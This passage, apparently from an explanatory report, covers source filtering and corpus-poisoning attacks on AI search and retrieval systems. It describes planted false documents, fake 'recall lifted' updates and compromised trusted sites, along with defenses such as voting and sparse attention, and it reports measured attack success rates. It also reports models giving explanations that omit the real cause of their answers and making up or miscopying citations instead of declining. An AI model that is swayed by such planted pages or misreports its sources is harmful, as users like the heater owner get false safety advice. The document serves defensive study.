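| Learned reranker | Only from logged scores | Yes, with the same version and the same candidate pages | Rarely | No, retraining can move other pages |
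| Verification module | Yes, if it logs its checks | Usually | To the check that failed, but not always further | Partly, since a new threshold affects every document |
| Model's own judgment | Partly, from the answer and its citations | Only roughly | Not reliably | No, a new prompt or more training can change other answers |

With an allowlist, the investigator looks up the regulator's web address and finds that nobody added it. Adding it fixes the heater answer. The side effects are also easy to predict, because the new entry admits only the regulator's pages, although those may include a public forum.

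A learned reranker is part of the pipeline, but it can be as opaque as the model that writes the answer. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon's table had one number for blogs and another for government sites, and anyone could read them. Developers train a learned reranker by showing a neural network many questions, each with a good page and a bad one, and adjusting its internal numbers until the good pages score higher. There may be hundreds of millions of these numbers, so if the network scores the notice at 0.31 and blog A at 0.62, no single one accounts for the difference. The investigator could reword the notice and watch the score, which might reveal that the network gives lower scores to pages with model numbers. But retraining it on more recall notices could also push regulators' pages up when someone asks which heater is quietest. It would be safer to add a separate rule that always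 passes on an official notice naming the product. An outsider could easily inspect that rule, although the reranker's scores would still be unexplained.

A verification module falls somewhere in between. Its log might show that it rejected the notice because three other pages contradicted it, and Cordon-MAS keeps short claims that an investigator could also read. If relaxing the threshold enough to admit the notice would also admit 40 other pages, ten of them false, the operator can at least count these before making the change. The effect of telling the answering model to trust regulators over everyone else is much harder to predict. That would probably fix the heater answer, but it might also make the model dismiss owners' reports of a smoking thermostat because the regulator hasn't confirmed them.

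Users see very little of this process. They get the citations, and OpenAI lets developers list the pages that a search consulted, but a page that a filter removed earlier probably appears in neither place. To show what the system excluded, an operator would have to record the candidate pages for each question, their scores, the rule that removed each excluded page and the version of every component. In the heater case, an entry such as "recall notice, rank 4, limit 3" would be enough to explain why the notice was missing, regardless of the model's own account of its sources.

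### Changing only the name of the source

An auditor can study a model's judgment without understanding its internal calculations, by changing only a document's stated source and comparing the answers. For the heater, the auditor would give the model the same four pages twice, once with the regulator's name on the notice and once with a shopping blog's.

Suppose an auditor does this for 100 yes-or-no questions about recalls, and 30 answers change. Some might have changed anyway, because models generate text with some randomness. The auditor should therefore also run each original version twice. If eight answers differ between those two runs, the label probably accounts for about 22 of the 30 changes.

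If 30 of 100 answers change when an auditor replaces the true source labels with false ones, the model's sensitivity to the label is 30%. That figure doesn't show whether the model should be that sensitive. A regulator's name is real evidence, and a model that ignored it would judge sources less well. To test whether the model uses the labels well, the auditor needs to know the correct answers. Since these are yes-or-no questions, exactly one answer in each changed pair is correct. If the true label produced the correct answer in 21 of the 30 pairs and the false label in nine, the true labels produced 12 more correct answers. If those figures were reversed, the sensitivity would still be 30%, but the true labels would have produced 12 fewer correct answers.

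The 70 unchanged answers also need checking, because a model that gives the seller's all-clear the same weight as a regulator's would look stable in this test. It should give the seller's less weight, even when the wording is identical.

An outsider can do all this through an ordinary developer account by supplying the documents directly, but that tests only the answering model. Documents supplied this way may never go through the filters, and an outsider can't change the name on a regulator's page in a live search index. Testing the whole system would require the operator to cooperate, for instance by providing a private copy of the index that the outsider can edit.

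### How author labels changed citations

In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, Abolghasemi (2026) swapped authorship labels on documents to study which ones models cite. Three models answered 500 questions from each of two standard datasets. Each question came with a list of retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. The prompt told the model to cite only documents that contained the answer. The labels stated whether a human or a language model had written each document, and were sometimes false.

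In some runs, the documents included paraphrases by Llama 3. The cleanest comparison used only human-written documents, so nothing but the labels changed. The document with the answer carried one label and all the others carried the opposite one. On Natural Questions, the results were:

| Model | Citation precision, answer labeled "LLM" | Citation precision, answer labeled "Human" | Correct answers, labeled "LLM" | Correct answers, labeled "Human" |
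| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 44.8% | 52.3% | 77.2% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.7% | 57.4% | 78.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4 | 65.8% | 69.1% | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Citation precision is the share of a model's cited documents that contain the answer, averaged over the questions. All three models cited more accurately when the document with the answer carried the human label. The same was true when every document was really a machine paraphrase. Abolghasemi reports that author information changed the quality of citations by 3 to 18%. That seems to mean percentage points, since the differences in precision and recall across the main label swaps run from 3.3 to 18.2. (Recall here is the share of questions for which the model cited the right document.)

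This sensitivity is easier to call a mistake than sensitivity to a regulator's name, because the prompt asked only whether the document contained the answer, and that doesn't depend on who wrote it.

The share of correct answers moved by only one to two and a half points, and for GPT-4 it moved the other way. An auditor who compared only the answers would have missed most of the effect. Averages can also hide changes on individual questions. In one test where a language model had written the documents containing the answers and humans had written the rest, adding accurate labels lowered GPT-4's average precision by 3.6 points, from 63.3% to 59.7%. Its precision on individual questions changed by an average of 9.7 points, but gains on some questions partly cancelled losses on others. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of the 9.7-point change.

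The GPT-4 version is from March 2023 and the other two models are small, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems. The test would work on any model, with other labels in place of "Human" and "LLM".

### Why a model's explanation may not be the real reason

If an investigator asks the model why it relied on the blogs, it can generate a sensible reason that played no part in the answer. The model generates its explanation in the same way as any other text, not from a record of its own calculations.

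Recent experiments give reason to doubt what models say about their sources. Schuster and colleagues found that models' direct ratings of sources sometimes contradicted their choices. In Search Engine Journal's shopping test, models often bought a deal they had just called suspicious. Researchers have also reported that newer models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor.

Swapping publisher labels is one way to check whether the model's explanations leave out something that affected its answers. Suppose that in the 30 pairs where the answer changed, 12 explanations include the publisher and the other 18 cover only dates and model numbers. Except where the answer changed by chance, those 18 explanations omit the publisher even though it affected the answer.

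The auditor can test a reason the model gave by editing the detail it refers to. If the stated reason for trusting the notice is that the heater's model number matched, the auditor can change that number to another heater's and ask again. An unchanged answer would show that the match wasn't necessary, but the match may still have influenced the first answer, since the regulator's name might have been enough on its own.

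People don't always report their reasons accurately either. An editor who put a fake recall site on an allowlist may insist she vetted it carefully. But lists still have an advantage, because the operator can delete the entry without learning why she added it, whereas retraining a model without knowing the cause of its error involves a lot of guesswork.

A model's explanation can be useful even if it isn't the real reason for its answer. Anyone can check the statement "The notice names this model number" by opening the notice. If it's true, the owner has good grounds for unplugging her heater, however the model arrived at its answer. The citations are especially important because she needs them to know what to open.

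### Whether the displayed source can be relied on

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test in which the Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked eight AI search tools to identify the sources of news excerpts. The researchers took one excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked every tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They chose only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results, so a tool with a working search had a fair chance of finding the article.

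When the tools couldn't answer accurately, they generally gave incorrect or speculative answers instead of declining. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. Some tools made up links or cited copied and syndicated versions of an article. A licensing deal with a publisher didn't guarantee that a tool would cite that publisher's work correctly.

In an audit, a link to a copy of a source is more misleading than a made-up link, which anyone can detect by clicking on it. An investigator who follows the link to the copy might look up the wrong publisher in the operator's allowlist and conclude that the filter had failed.

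The Tow Center's task also differs from ordinary use. Most people ask a question, get an answer with sources, and need to know whether those sources support it. Abolghasemi's figures better reflect this use. In the test where GPT-4's precision was 63.3% without labels, it answered 73.6% of the questions correctly but cited the document with the answer for only 68.8%. So for at least 4.8% of the questions, it answered correctly without citing that document.

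Later tests are broader, but none is a strict replication. Research by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union covered four assistants, 14 languages and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. It found that 45% of responses to news questions had a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead the user. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* reported on a study in which Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. The answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time.

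Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error. Much of the rest of the 90% presumably comes from judgments about bias and sources, which depend on who is grading. NPR's test of foreign propaganda had more encouraging results, but it didn't measure citation accuracy, and it relied on fact-checks from NewsGuard, the ratings company, to analyze the answers.

### Who rates the raters

NewsGuard (2026) announced in May that its reliability ratings "now appear in ChatGPT and Gemini responses". NewsGuard's own browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, adds the ratings as a score beside each source the chatbot cites. In the company's example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, and the extension shows a score of 15 out of 100 along with the journalistic standards that TASS violated.

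A user can see that decision and some of the reasons for it, which is more than most filters offer. But the score appears after the model has read the page and written its answer, so it can warn her but can't change how the model used the page. The score also depends on which source the chatbot cites. If it cites a copy of a TASS story on another site, she would presumably see that site's score, if it has one. NewsGuard covers more than 35,000 sources but could easily miss a small shopping blog.

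In June, NewsGuard launched its own chatbot, which answers only from 12,000 publishers that its journalists have vetted and pays those it cites. The company now rates sources, labels other companies' citations, runs an allowlist and audits chatbots, as it did before the US elections. If it misjudges a publisher, the same mistake could appear in all of these. Someone who found the same verdict in the label, the chatbot and the audit might mistake it for three independent judgments.

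Ratings like these have led to political and legal disputes in the United States. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, Brendan Carr, who chairs the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard in November 2024 of belonging to a "censorship cartel". Andrew Ferguson, now chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said NewsGuard seemed to give major left-leaning outlets "a free pass". In May 2025, the FTC demanded records going back to 2018, including NewsGuard's methods and its customers' names.

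NewsGuard gave the FTC more than 41,000 pages of records. In January, its *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) called the FTC's demand unconstitutional retaliation for its journalism, and the company sued in February. The FTC rejected the petition in March but dropped the demand in April, saying that settlements with three advertising companies had made the records unnecessary. NewsGuard continued its lawsuit because those settlements, like an earlier order on the merger of the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic, restrict agencies' use of ratings like its own.

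The FTC's case is about competition. PYMNTS's *Ad Agencies Resolve FTC Charges of Illegal Digital Ad Boycotts* describes the FTC's allegation that, from 2018, ad agencies worked through trade associations to impose common "brand safety" standards, which are rules about where ads may appear. On this view, publishers that fail a shared standard lose money from many advertisers at once, and agencies no longer compete over which standard to use. Ferguson wrote in *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* that the demand to NewsGuard was one of 17 still outstanding, and that sending so many to different organizations was inconsistent with retaliation. He also defended his earlier statement, which cited a congressional staff report accusing NewsGuard and others of steering advertising money through "an unavoidable partisan lens".

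NewsGuard says its criteria are transparent and apolitical. FIRE, the free-speech group that represents it in court, points out that low-rated sites across the political spectrum have objected to their scores. The R Street Institute's *A First Amendment Win* adds that the first draft of the FTC's Omnicom order did not ban third-party news ratings. Newsmax, a conservative outlet with a low score, then filed a 14-page comment asking the FTC to make the order cover NewsGuard.

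Newsmax's comment is reasonable evidence of who wanted the ban, but it doesn't show whether Newsmax deserved its score. Complaints from both left and right don't show that a rater is fair either, since it can annoy both sides and still be harsher on one. The courts haven't settled the matter. The judge refused a preliminary injunction in April because, according to NewsGuard's attorney, the company hadn't shown irreparable harm. Perlman (2026), in *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, reports that appeal judges also asked about harm on October 6.

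The orders bind advertising agencies, not AI developers, but they suggest what a similar rule for AI search might do. The FTC's order bars the agency WPP from directing advertisers' money based on views on the "veracity of news reporting" or adherence to journalistic standards set by a third party, unless an advertiser explicitly asks it to. An AI developer under such a rule couldn't use NewsGuard's scores as a default filter, but a hospital or a school could still ask for one. Each customer would be responsible for its own list, and most would probably never set one up.

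An auditor could test the raters much as they would test a model. Some analysts would rate a sample of articles with the publishers' names removed, and others would rate the same articles with the names showing. If the names raised scores for left-leaning outlets and lowered them for right-leaning ones, or the reverse, that would be direct evidence of a slant. The test couldn't cover everything that goes into a publisher's reputation, such as whether it corrects its mistakes, but a developer would learn more about the ratings from it than from the number of publishers complaining about them.

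## How each approach fails under attack

Suppose someone wants owners of the recalled heater to believe it is safe, and has the time and money to publish pages that say so. Every defense described so far would fail against some attacker, so a developer needs to know how each one fails. A system fails gracefully if its accuracy falls slowly as false evidence increases, if it declines to answer when it can't determine what is true, and if one successful attack affects only a few questions.

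A defense can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Blogs can't affect a system that reads only the regulator's website, but an attacker who broke into that website could change the system's answers about every product listed there. A single blog may mislead a model that searches the open web, but only on the questions that blog covers.

The attack success rate leaves out most of the ways each approach fails. Researchers usually measure it with a fixed number of false documents and only on the questions the attacker targeted. It also counts a correct answer, a refusal and an unrelated wrong answer the same way, because none contains the attacker's answer.

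### One false document against five defenses

The *DenialRAG* researchers planted one false document per question and tested it against five defenses on six models. They used 100 questions from each of three datasets, all of which the system had answered correctly from clean documents, and gave the model five passages at a time. In their main attack, the false document names the correct answer, denies it and supports a wrong one. These are *DenialRAG*'s attack success rates on Natural Questions, in percent, for four of the defenses:

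| Model | No defense | Instruction to be skeptical | TrustRAG filter | Separate answers, then a vote | Reconciling passages with the model's own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 89 | 86 | 53 | 17 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 81 | 50 | 18 | 52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84 | 46 | 48 | 12 | 33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 18 | 41 | 12 | 68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69 | 19 | 36 | 15 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 60 | 28 | 26 | 8 | 62 |

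The remaining defense, rewriting the question before the search, lowered these rates by 8 to 16 points. It made almost no difference on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from more than one document.

The vote did best for five of the six models. The other defenses' results depended heavily on the model writing the answer. An instruction to be skeptical barely helped Mistral 7B, but it cut GPT-5-mini's rate from 79% to 18%, not far above the vote's 12%. This is further evidence that better models judge sources better, and an instruction takes much less computation than running the model on each group of passages separately. Reconciliation was the best defense for GPT-5.2 but useless for DeepSeek-V4-flash.

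When only one document was false, TrustRAG had to detect it mostly by its conflicts with what the model learned in training. A false document that offers a plausible reason for the conflict may be harder to catch.

An attack's success also depends on the kind of false claim it makes. The researchers also tested documents that state a wrong answer outright, attribute it to invented experts, or present the right answer as out of date (a false update), as well as an attack that works more like an injected instruction. With no defense, the denial succeeded 83.5% of the time on four cheaper models and 53.2% on four leading ones. The false update's success rate fell much less, from 76.5% to 64.7%. Against GPT-5.5, the false update succeeded 69% to 91% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 31% to 44% for the denial.

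A plausible explanation is that a capable model can use its training to reject a denial of an established fact, but not to tell whether the fact has changed since. For the heater, the dangerous page may be one that mentions the recall but claims the regulator has since lifted it. A model can check that claim only against a current source it has reason to trust.

Adding clean passages did little to reduce the false one's influence. With up to 20 retrieved passages, the denial still succeeded 87% to 93% of the time on Mistral 7B and 83% to 90% on Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are small, so these results are a poor guide to whether newer ones benefit from more evidence.

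### Answers that mention a false claim without believing it

The researchers counted an attack as successful whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the response. A response like "one page says there is no recall, but the regulator's notice contradicts it" could therefore count as a success. They also didn't count refusals, so their figures measure how often the false answer appeared, but not what the user got when it didn't.

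Dahal and Xiong show how much this can matter. They ran each question four times, with and without planted documents and with and without a defense, and scored the responses in two ways. One was a search for the attacker's answer, and the other was a language model's judgment of whether the response endorsed it. With one planted document among five passages, Llama 3 8B gave these results on 100 Natural Questions queries:

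| Defense | Responses containing the attacker's answer | Responses judged to endorse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64 | 42 |
| Instruction to be cautious | 70 | 55 |
| Vote on keywords | 42 | 20 |
| TrustRAG | 46 | 7 |

The vote looks slightly better than TrustRAG in the first column and much worse in the second. On HotpotQA, the number of responses containing the attacker's answer stayed at 60 with TrustRAG, which removed the answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. When the researchers read all 40, they confirmed 16 of the removals but only six of the introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

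Those six still matter, because the defense caused them. A developer who looks only at the attacks a defense stopped will never see them.

TrustRAG's 7% also may not mean users got good answers. On 200 ordinary questions with nothing planted, the judging model couldn't determine whether 139 of TrustRAG's responses were correct, compared with 66 when there was no defense. Many of them may have been vague. A vague answer would be safer for the heater's owner than a false one, but she still wouldn't know whether to unplug it.

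The instruction to be cautious increased endorsement of false answers, from 42% to 55% here and from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA. This seems to conflict with the large gains for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 in the earlier test, but that test used different instructions and models, and the small Llama model gained only seven points in it. Caution may help only when a model can tell which document to distrust. Dahal and Xiong also adapted the defenses to fit their test, so the originals might perform differently.

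The judging model gave a definite verdict on whether a response endorsed the false claim in 69 cases, and it agreed with human annotators in 64 of them. It gave no definite verdict on another 26.

In Dahal and Xiong's tests on HotpotQA, 17 of 100 responses contained the attacker's answer even when nobody had planted anything. In the *DenialRAG* test, attacks still succeeded 10% to 42% of the time on HotpotQA despite the vote, but no more than 18% of the time on Natural Questions. Part of that difference may come from HotpotQA responses that would have contained the attacker's answer without an attack.

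Their retrieval-score detector caught nearly every successful attack on HotpotQA that used one planted document, but none that used five. The system abstains when the detector finds an odd pattern, but if the detector misses a successful attack, the user gets the false answer with no warning. The models in Shah and Ozgur's test similarly stayed confident while giving wrong answers.

### How quickly accuracy falls

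To see how fast each method gets worse, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, varied only the amount of false evidence. They tested each method on 638 claims about politics, medicine, science, history, celebrities and everyday life. The method received three documents for each claim and had to label it true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false or uncertain. The team then replaced one, two or all three documents with false ones.

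The most damaging documents on average were genuine news or institutional texts in which the team had altered a key fact, such as a drug dosage or a date. With those, GPT-5.4's accuracy, in percent, was:

| Method | None altered | One altered | Two altered | All three altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One judgment from all the documents | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| Arguments for and against, then a verdict | 51.7 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 9.1 |
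| Separate check of each fact | 49.2 | 16.8 | 11.0 | 4.4 |
| Assessment of the evidence in stages | 53.9 | 32.9 | 17.1 | 6.3 |

Across these four methods and the two models in the study (the other was DeepSeek-V4-Flash), average accuracy fell from 51% to 28% with one altered document, 21% with two and 9% with three. The first altered document caused the largest drop, even though the other two were still genuine. Siding with the majority would have made that drop much smaller if each genuine document was enough to settle the claim, but that isn't always so. Each false document replaced a genuine one, which may have been the only one with the relevant fact, so some of the drop comes from lost evidence rather than bad judgment.

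When all three documents were altered, the models did worse than random guessing among the six labels, which would be right about 17% of the time. A model that noticed it had no reliable evidence could have answered "uncertain" or relied on what it learned in training.

The simplest method held up best against one altered document on both models. Splitting a claim into separate facts doesn't help if the model checks every fact against the same altered text. Checking each fact separately also took DeepSeek-V4-Flash about four times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per correct answer on clean documents.

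The method that argues both sides fell from 51.7% to 9.2%, but a second score suggests a milder failure. Wang and colleagues also gave partial credit, deducting a quarter of the full score for each step between the chosen label and the right one. On that score, the method averaged 61.4% with one altered document. If 9.2% of its answers earned full credit, the rest averaged about 57%, or about 1.7 steps from the right label. GPT-5.4 was probably moving toward "half true" more often than it was calling true claims false.

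When a model fails, "half true" may still be a fair summary of conflicting reports about a celebrity rumor. It would be a strange thing to tell the heater's owner about the recall, though it might at least prompt her to check. The partial-credit score can't show how often the models answered "uncertain", because a wrong "uncertain" gets zero, the same as answering "false" about a true claim.

### What a vote can guarantee

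Researchers measure most defenses by their success rate against the particular attacks they tried. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) sought a guarantee against any attack that uses a limited number of false passages. Their system, RobustRAG, was the voting method in the *DenialRAG* comparison.

In a simplified version, the model answers a multiple-choice question from each of ten passages separately, and software counts the answers. Suppose the correct answer leads by seven votes to two, and the tenth passage produces "I don't know". If an attacker corrupts two passages that supported the correct answer, the correct answer still wins by five votes to four. If the attacker corrupts three, the correct answer loses by four votes to five.

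A corrupted passage can take at most one vote from the correct answer and give at most one to its rival. The correct answer therefore survives any c corrupted passages if

lead > 2c

A lead of five is safe when c is 2, because 5 is more than 4, but not when c is 3. Persuasive writing doesn't change this, because each passage gets only one vote.

Xiang and colleagues tested the guarantee with one false passage among ten. On multiple-choice questions, Mistral 7B answered 81% correctly without an attack and was guaranteed to answer at least 71% correctly under any attack of this size. On questions with short written answers, guaranteed accuracy was only 26% to 38%, compared with 53% to 71% without an attack. The attacks they tried succeeded at most 15% of the time, doing less harm than the guarantees allow for. The models are now old and most of the tests had only 100 questions, but the arithmetic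 of the vote applies to any model.

Written answers are harder to guarantee because two correct answers may use different words. RobustRAG can extract keywords from each separate answer, keep those that appear often enough, and have the model write a final answer from those keywords alone. In its standard setting for short answers, a keyword must appear in at least 20% of the separate answers or in three of them, whichever is fewer. RobustRAG therefore drops a word that comes from only one false passage when there are ten answers, but keeps it when there are five or fewer, so questions covered by few pages lose this protection.

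The guarantee depends on few passages being false. It fell to zero when five of the ten were false, and Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't find the right answer from such passages alone. The three heater blogs outnumber the notice even without an attack, and in a data void a single planted page can be the majority. Cordon-MAS is similarly weak against planted documents that support one another.

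This kind of guarantee also has limited use in practice, because calculating it requires the right answer and a set of passages known to be genuine. A developer has both in a test but not when a user asks a question. The developer can state a minimum accuracy for a test set, but can't promise the heater's owner that her answer is safe, because a wrong answer can also have a large lead.

Two newer systems also come with proofs. One of them, *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), filters out documents that shift a model's internal calculations in a different direction from the majority. Its proof also assumes that most documents are honest, and that genuine and false documents produce clearly different shifts. The researchers warn that attackers who know a defense can imitate the signals many earlier defenses rely on, such as consistency between texts.

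*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen and Imana, 2025) gives priority to documents with stronger signs of reliability, such as a high search ranking. This could reduce the dependence on the number of sources, because one strong source could count for more than several weak ones. Shen and Imana argue that a high ranking is hard for an attacker to fake because search companies have spent decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues, however, consider rankings and dates too easy to manipulate and leave them out of their guarantee. The heater example favors Xiang and colleagues' view, since all three blogs outranked the notice simply by being worded like the question.

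### Isolating documents inside the model

RobustRAG keeps passages apart by running the model on each group of them separately, which took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long in Xiang and colleagues' tests. This separation also makes it hard to answer questions that combine facts from two passages. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) describes a method that keeps documents apart within a single run.

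When a language model reads several documents in a row, its representation of each word depends on all the words before it, including those in earlier documents. A false document can therefore change how the model represents a genuine one that follows it. Dekel and colleagues' method, SDAG, blocks attention between documents. The model still attends to every document when it processes the question and writes the answer. It can therefore combine facts from several documents, but a false document can still affect the answer directly.

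With one false document among five, Llama 8B gave these results, in percent:

| Dataset | Attack success, ordinary model | Attack success, SDAG | Correct, ordinary model | Correct, SDAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 68 | 41 | 15 | 23 |
| TriviaQA | 47 | 20 | 54 | 69 |
| Natural Questions | 41 | 17 | 33 | 37 |

On Natural Questions, SDAG cut attack success by 24 points but raised correct answers by only four. Dekel and colleagues note that it sometimes moves the model from the attacker's answer to a different wrong one.

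SDAG's protection weakens as the number of false documents grows. On HotpotQA, SDAG reduced attack success from 77% to 63% with two false documents among five, and from 82% to 67% with three among ten. SDAG also did better than the ordinary model against attackers who had extra information, including one who revised the false document after seeing SDAG's response.

SDAG has no guaranteed minimum accuracy under attack, unlike a vote. Like CrAM, it works only with models that developers run themselves. It also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, though brief extra training restored it.

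### When someone breaks into a trusted site

An allowlist can work even when false pages outnumber accurate ones. If no listed page covers a question, the system can report that it found nothing, which is usually a graceful way to fail.

Filtering fails much worse if someone takes over a listed site. The filter then passes every false page on that site, and the user sees an official citation beside the wrong answer. A closed collection has the same weakness. For its single-document attack, *DenialRAG* assumes an attacker who can, for example, change one entry in a company's internal knowledge base.

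Suppose two systems each answer a million questions a year. One searches the open web, where 2,000 of its questions bring up a planted page, and its model relies on that page one time in five, giving 400 wrong answers spread over the year. The other uses an allowlist, and one site on it supplies the evidence for 100,000 of its answers. If someone takes over that site and falsifies every page for a week, the system gives about 1,900 wrong answers.

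If the chance of such a break-in is 2% a year, the allowlist averages about 38 wrong answers a year from this cause, roughly a tenth of the open system's total. The break-in would have to last 73 days for the two averages to be equal. But an operator may care about more than the average, because false safety advice given to 1,900 people in one week could do serious damage before anyone noticed. An attacker who changed only a few pages would affect fewer people but might go undetected for longer.

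Wang and colleagues' altered documents are the closest tested equivalent to pages from a compromised trusted site, because they kept the style and apparent origin of the originals. Averaged over the tests with one, two or three false documents, accuracy was 19.4% with altered texts, against 24.3% to 29.6% for the other three kinds of attack. The test involved no real break-in, so it shows only that models have trouble detecting altered genuine text, not how often such break-ins happen.

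This result counts against relying on the model as a second check. The filter let the altered notice through because of its source's reputation, and a model that judges sources partly by reputation would give the notice extra weight for the same reason. If the heater's owner asked for the recalled product's model number, the model would have no basis for detecting a wrong digit on an official page.

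A short list also makes answers depend more on each site. If the regulator is the only listed source on recalls, one break-in can falsify all the evidence. If the list also includes the manufacturer and a consumer group, the model might notice that the sources disagree, although one altered document among three was enough to cause most of the damage in Wang and colleagues' test. An operator could add checks that don't depend on the model's judgment, such as comparing each listed page with a saved copy and holding back any page where a model number or dosage has changed. Some of those changes will be corrections, so a person would have to review them quickly.

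The number of affected users also depends on how fast the operator finds the source of a wrong answer. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) treats finding the source as a separate stage of defense, called traceback, alongside retrieval, reranking and generation. With an allowlist, the operator can stop the damage by removing one entry. But if a model generally tends to accept false updates, attackers can exploit that on any question where they can get a page retrieved.

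### Whether two defenses are better than one

A developer could use a filter to remove most false pages and rely on the model to reject the rest. Suppose the filter lets through 10% of false pages and the model would accept 20% of all false pages if it read them. The combined failure rate depends on whether the same pages get past both defenses. It is 2% if the failures are independent and 10% if the model accepts every page the filter misses.

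The cases in between depend on the correlation r, which is 0 when the failures are independent and higher when the same pages tend to defeat both defenses:

joint failure = pq + r × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If the two approaches fail with probabilities p = 0.10 and q = 0.20, the probability that both fail is 0.02 + 0.12r, where r is the correlation between their failures. A modest correlation of 0.25 raises that probability to 5%, from 2% when the failures are uncorrelated.

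Dekel and colleagues provide some relevant data. They tested RAGDefender, the filter that looks for passages resembling one another, both alone and together with SDAG. The last column below shows what the combined rate would be if each defense stopped the same share of attacks as it did alone, independently of the other. With two false documents among ten, for example, RAGDefender left 28/77 of the successful attacks and SDAG left 50/77. Together they should leave 24% of the original 77%, or 18%. The attack success rates on HotpotQA, in percent, were:

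| False documents | No defense | RAGDefender | SDAG | Both | Both, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 5 | 68 | 70 | 41 | 50 | 42 |
| 1 of 10 | 66 | 25 | 28 | 14 | 11 |
| 2 of 5 | 77 | 32 | 63 | 28 | 26 |
| 2 of 10 | 77 | 28 | 50 | 19 | 18 |
| 3 of 10 | 82 | 38 | 67 | 26 | 31 |

In most rows, the combination did about as well as it would if the two defenses failed independently. With two false documents among ten, the results for the three datasets imply correlations between failures of roughly 0.05 to 0.2. If correlations in that range applied to the earlier example, the joint failure rate would be between 2.6% and 4.4%. This is a rough estimate because Dekel and colleagues report totals, not which questions each defense failed on. They also used one filter, small models and falsehoods written for the experiment.

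In the top row, where one of the five documents was false, adding the RAGDefender filter to SDAG raised attack success from 41% to 50% and lowered accuracy from 23% to 15%. RAGDefender always removes something, so it probably removed genuine passages, leaving fewer to contradict the false one. The formula can't represent this because it assumes that each defense works as well in combination as it does alone.

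Fewer successful attacks also didn't always mean more correct answers. With two false documents among ten, 21% of answers on HotpotQA were correct with RAGDefender alone, compared with 18% with the combination.

Defenses are more likely to fail independently if they use different information. An allowlist checks only the web address, so a persuasive blog is no more likely to get past it than a clumsy one. Adding a second language model helps less, because both models may accept the same false update.

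An allowlist and a model can both miss the same false pages when an attacker has taken over a listed site. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 false pages are on unlisted sites and ten are on a compromised regulator's site. The list blocks all 990 and passes the ten. The model would accept 20% of the pages on unlisted sites but nine of the ten that appear to come from the regulator. Nine false pages therefore get past both, all with an official citation. Multiplying the overall rates at which the list passes false pages (1%) and the model would accept them (20.7%) predicts only about two. To catch the nine, the operator would need a check that relies on neither the regulator's address nor its reputation, such as the comparison with a saved copy.
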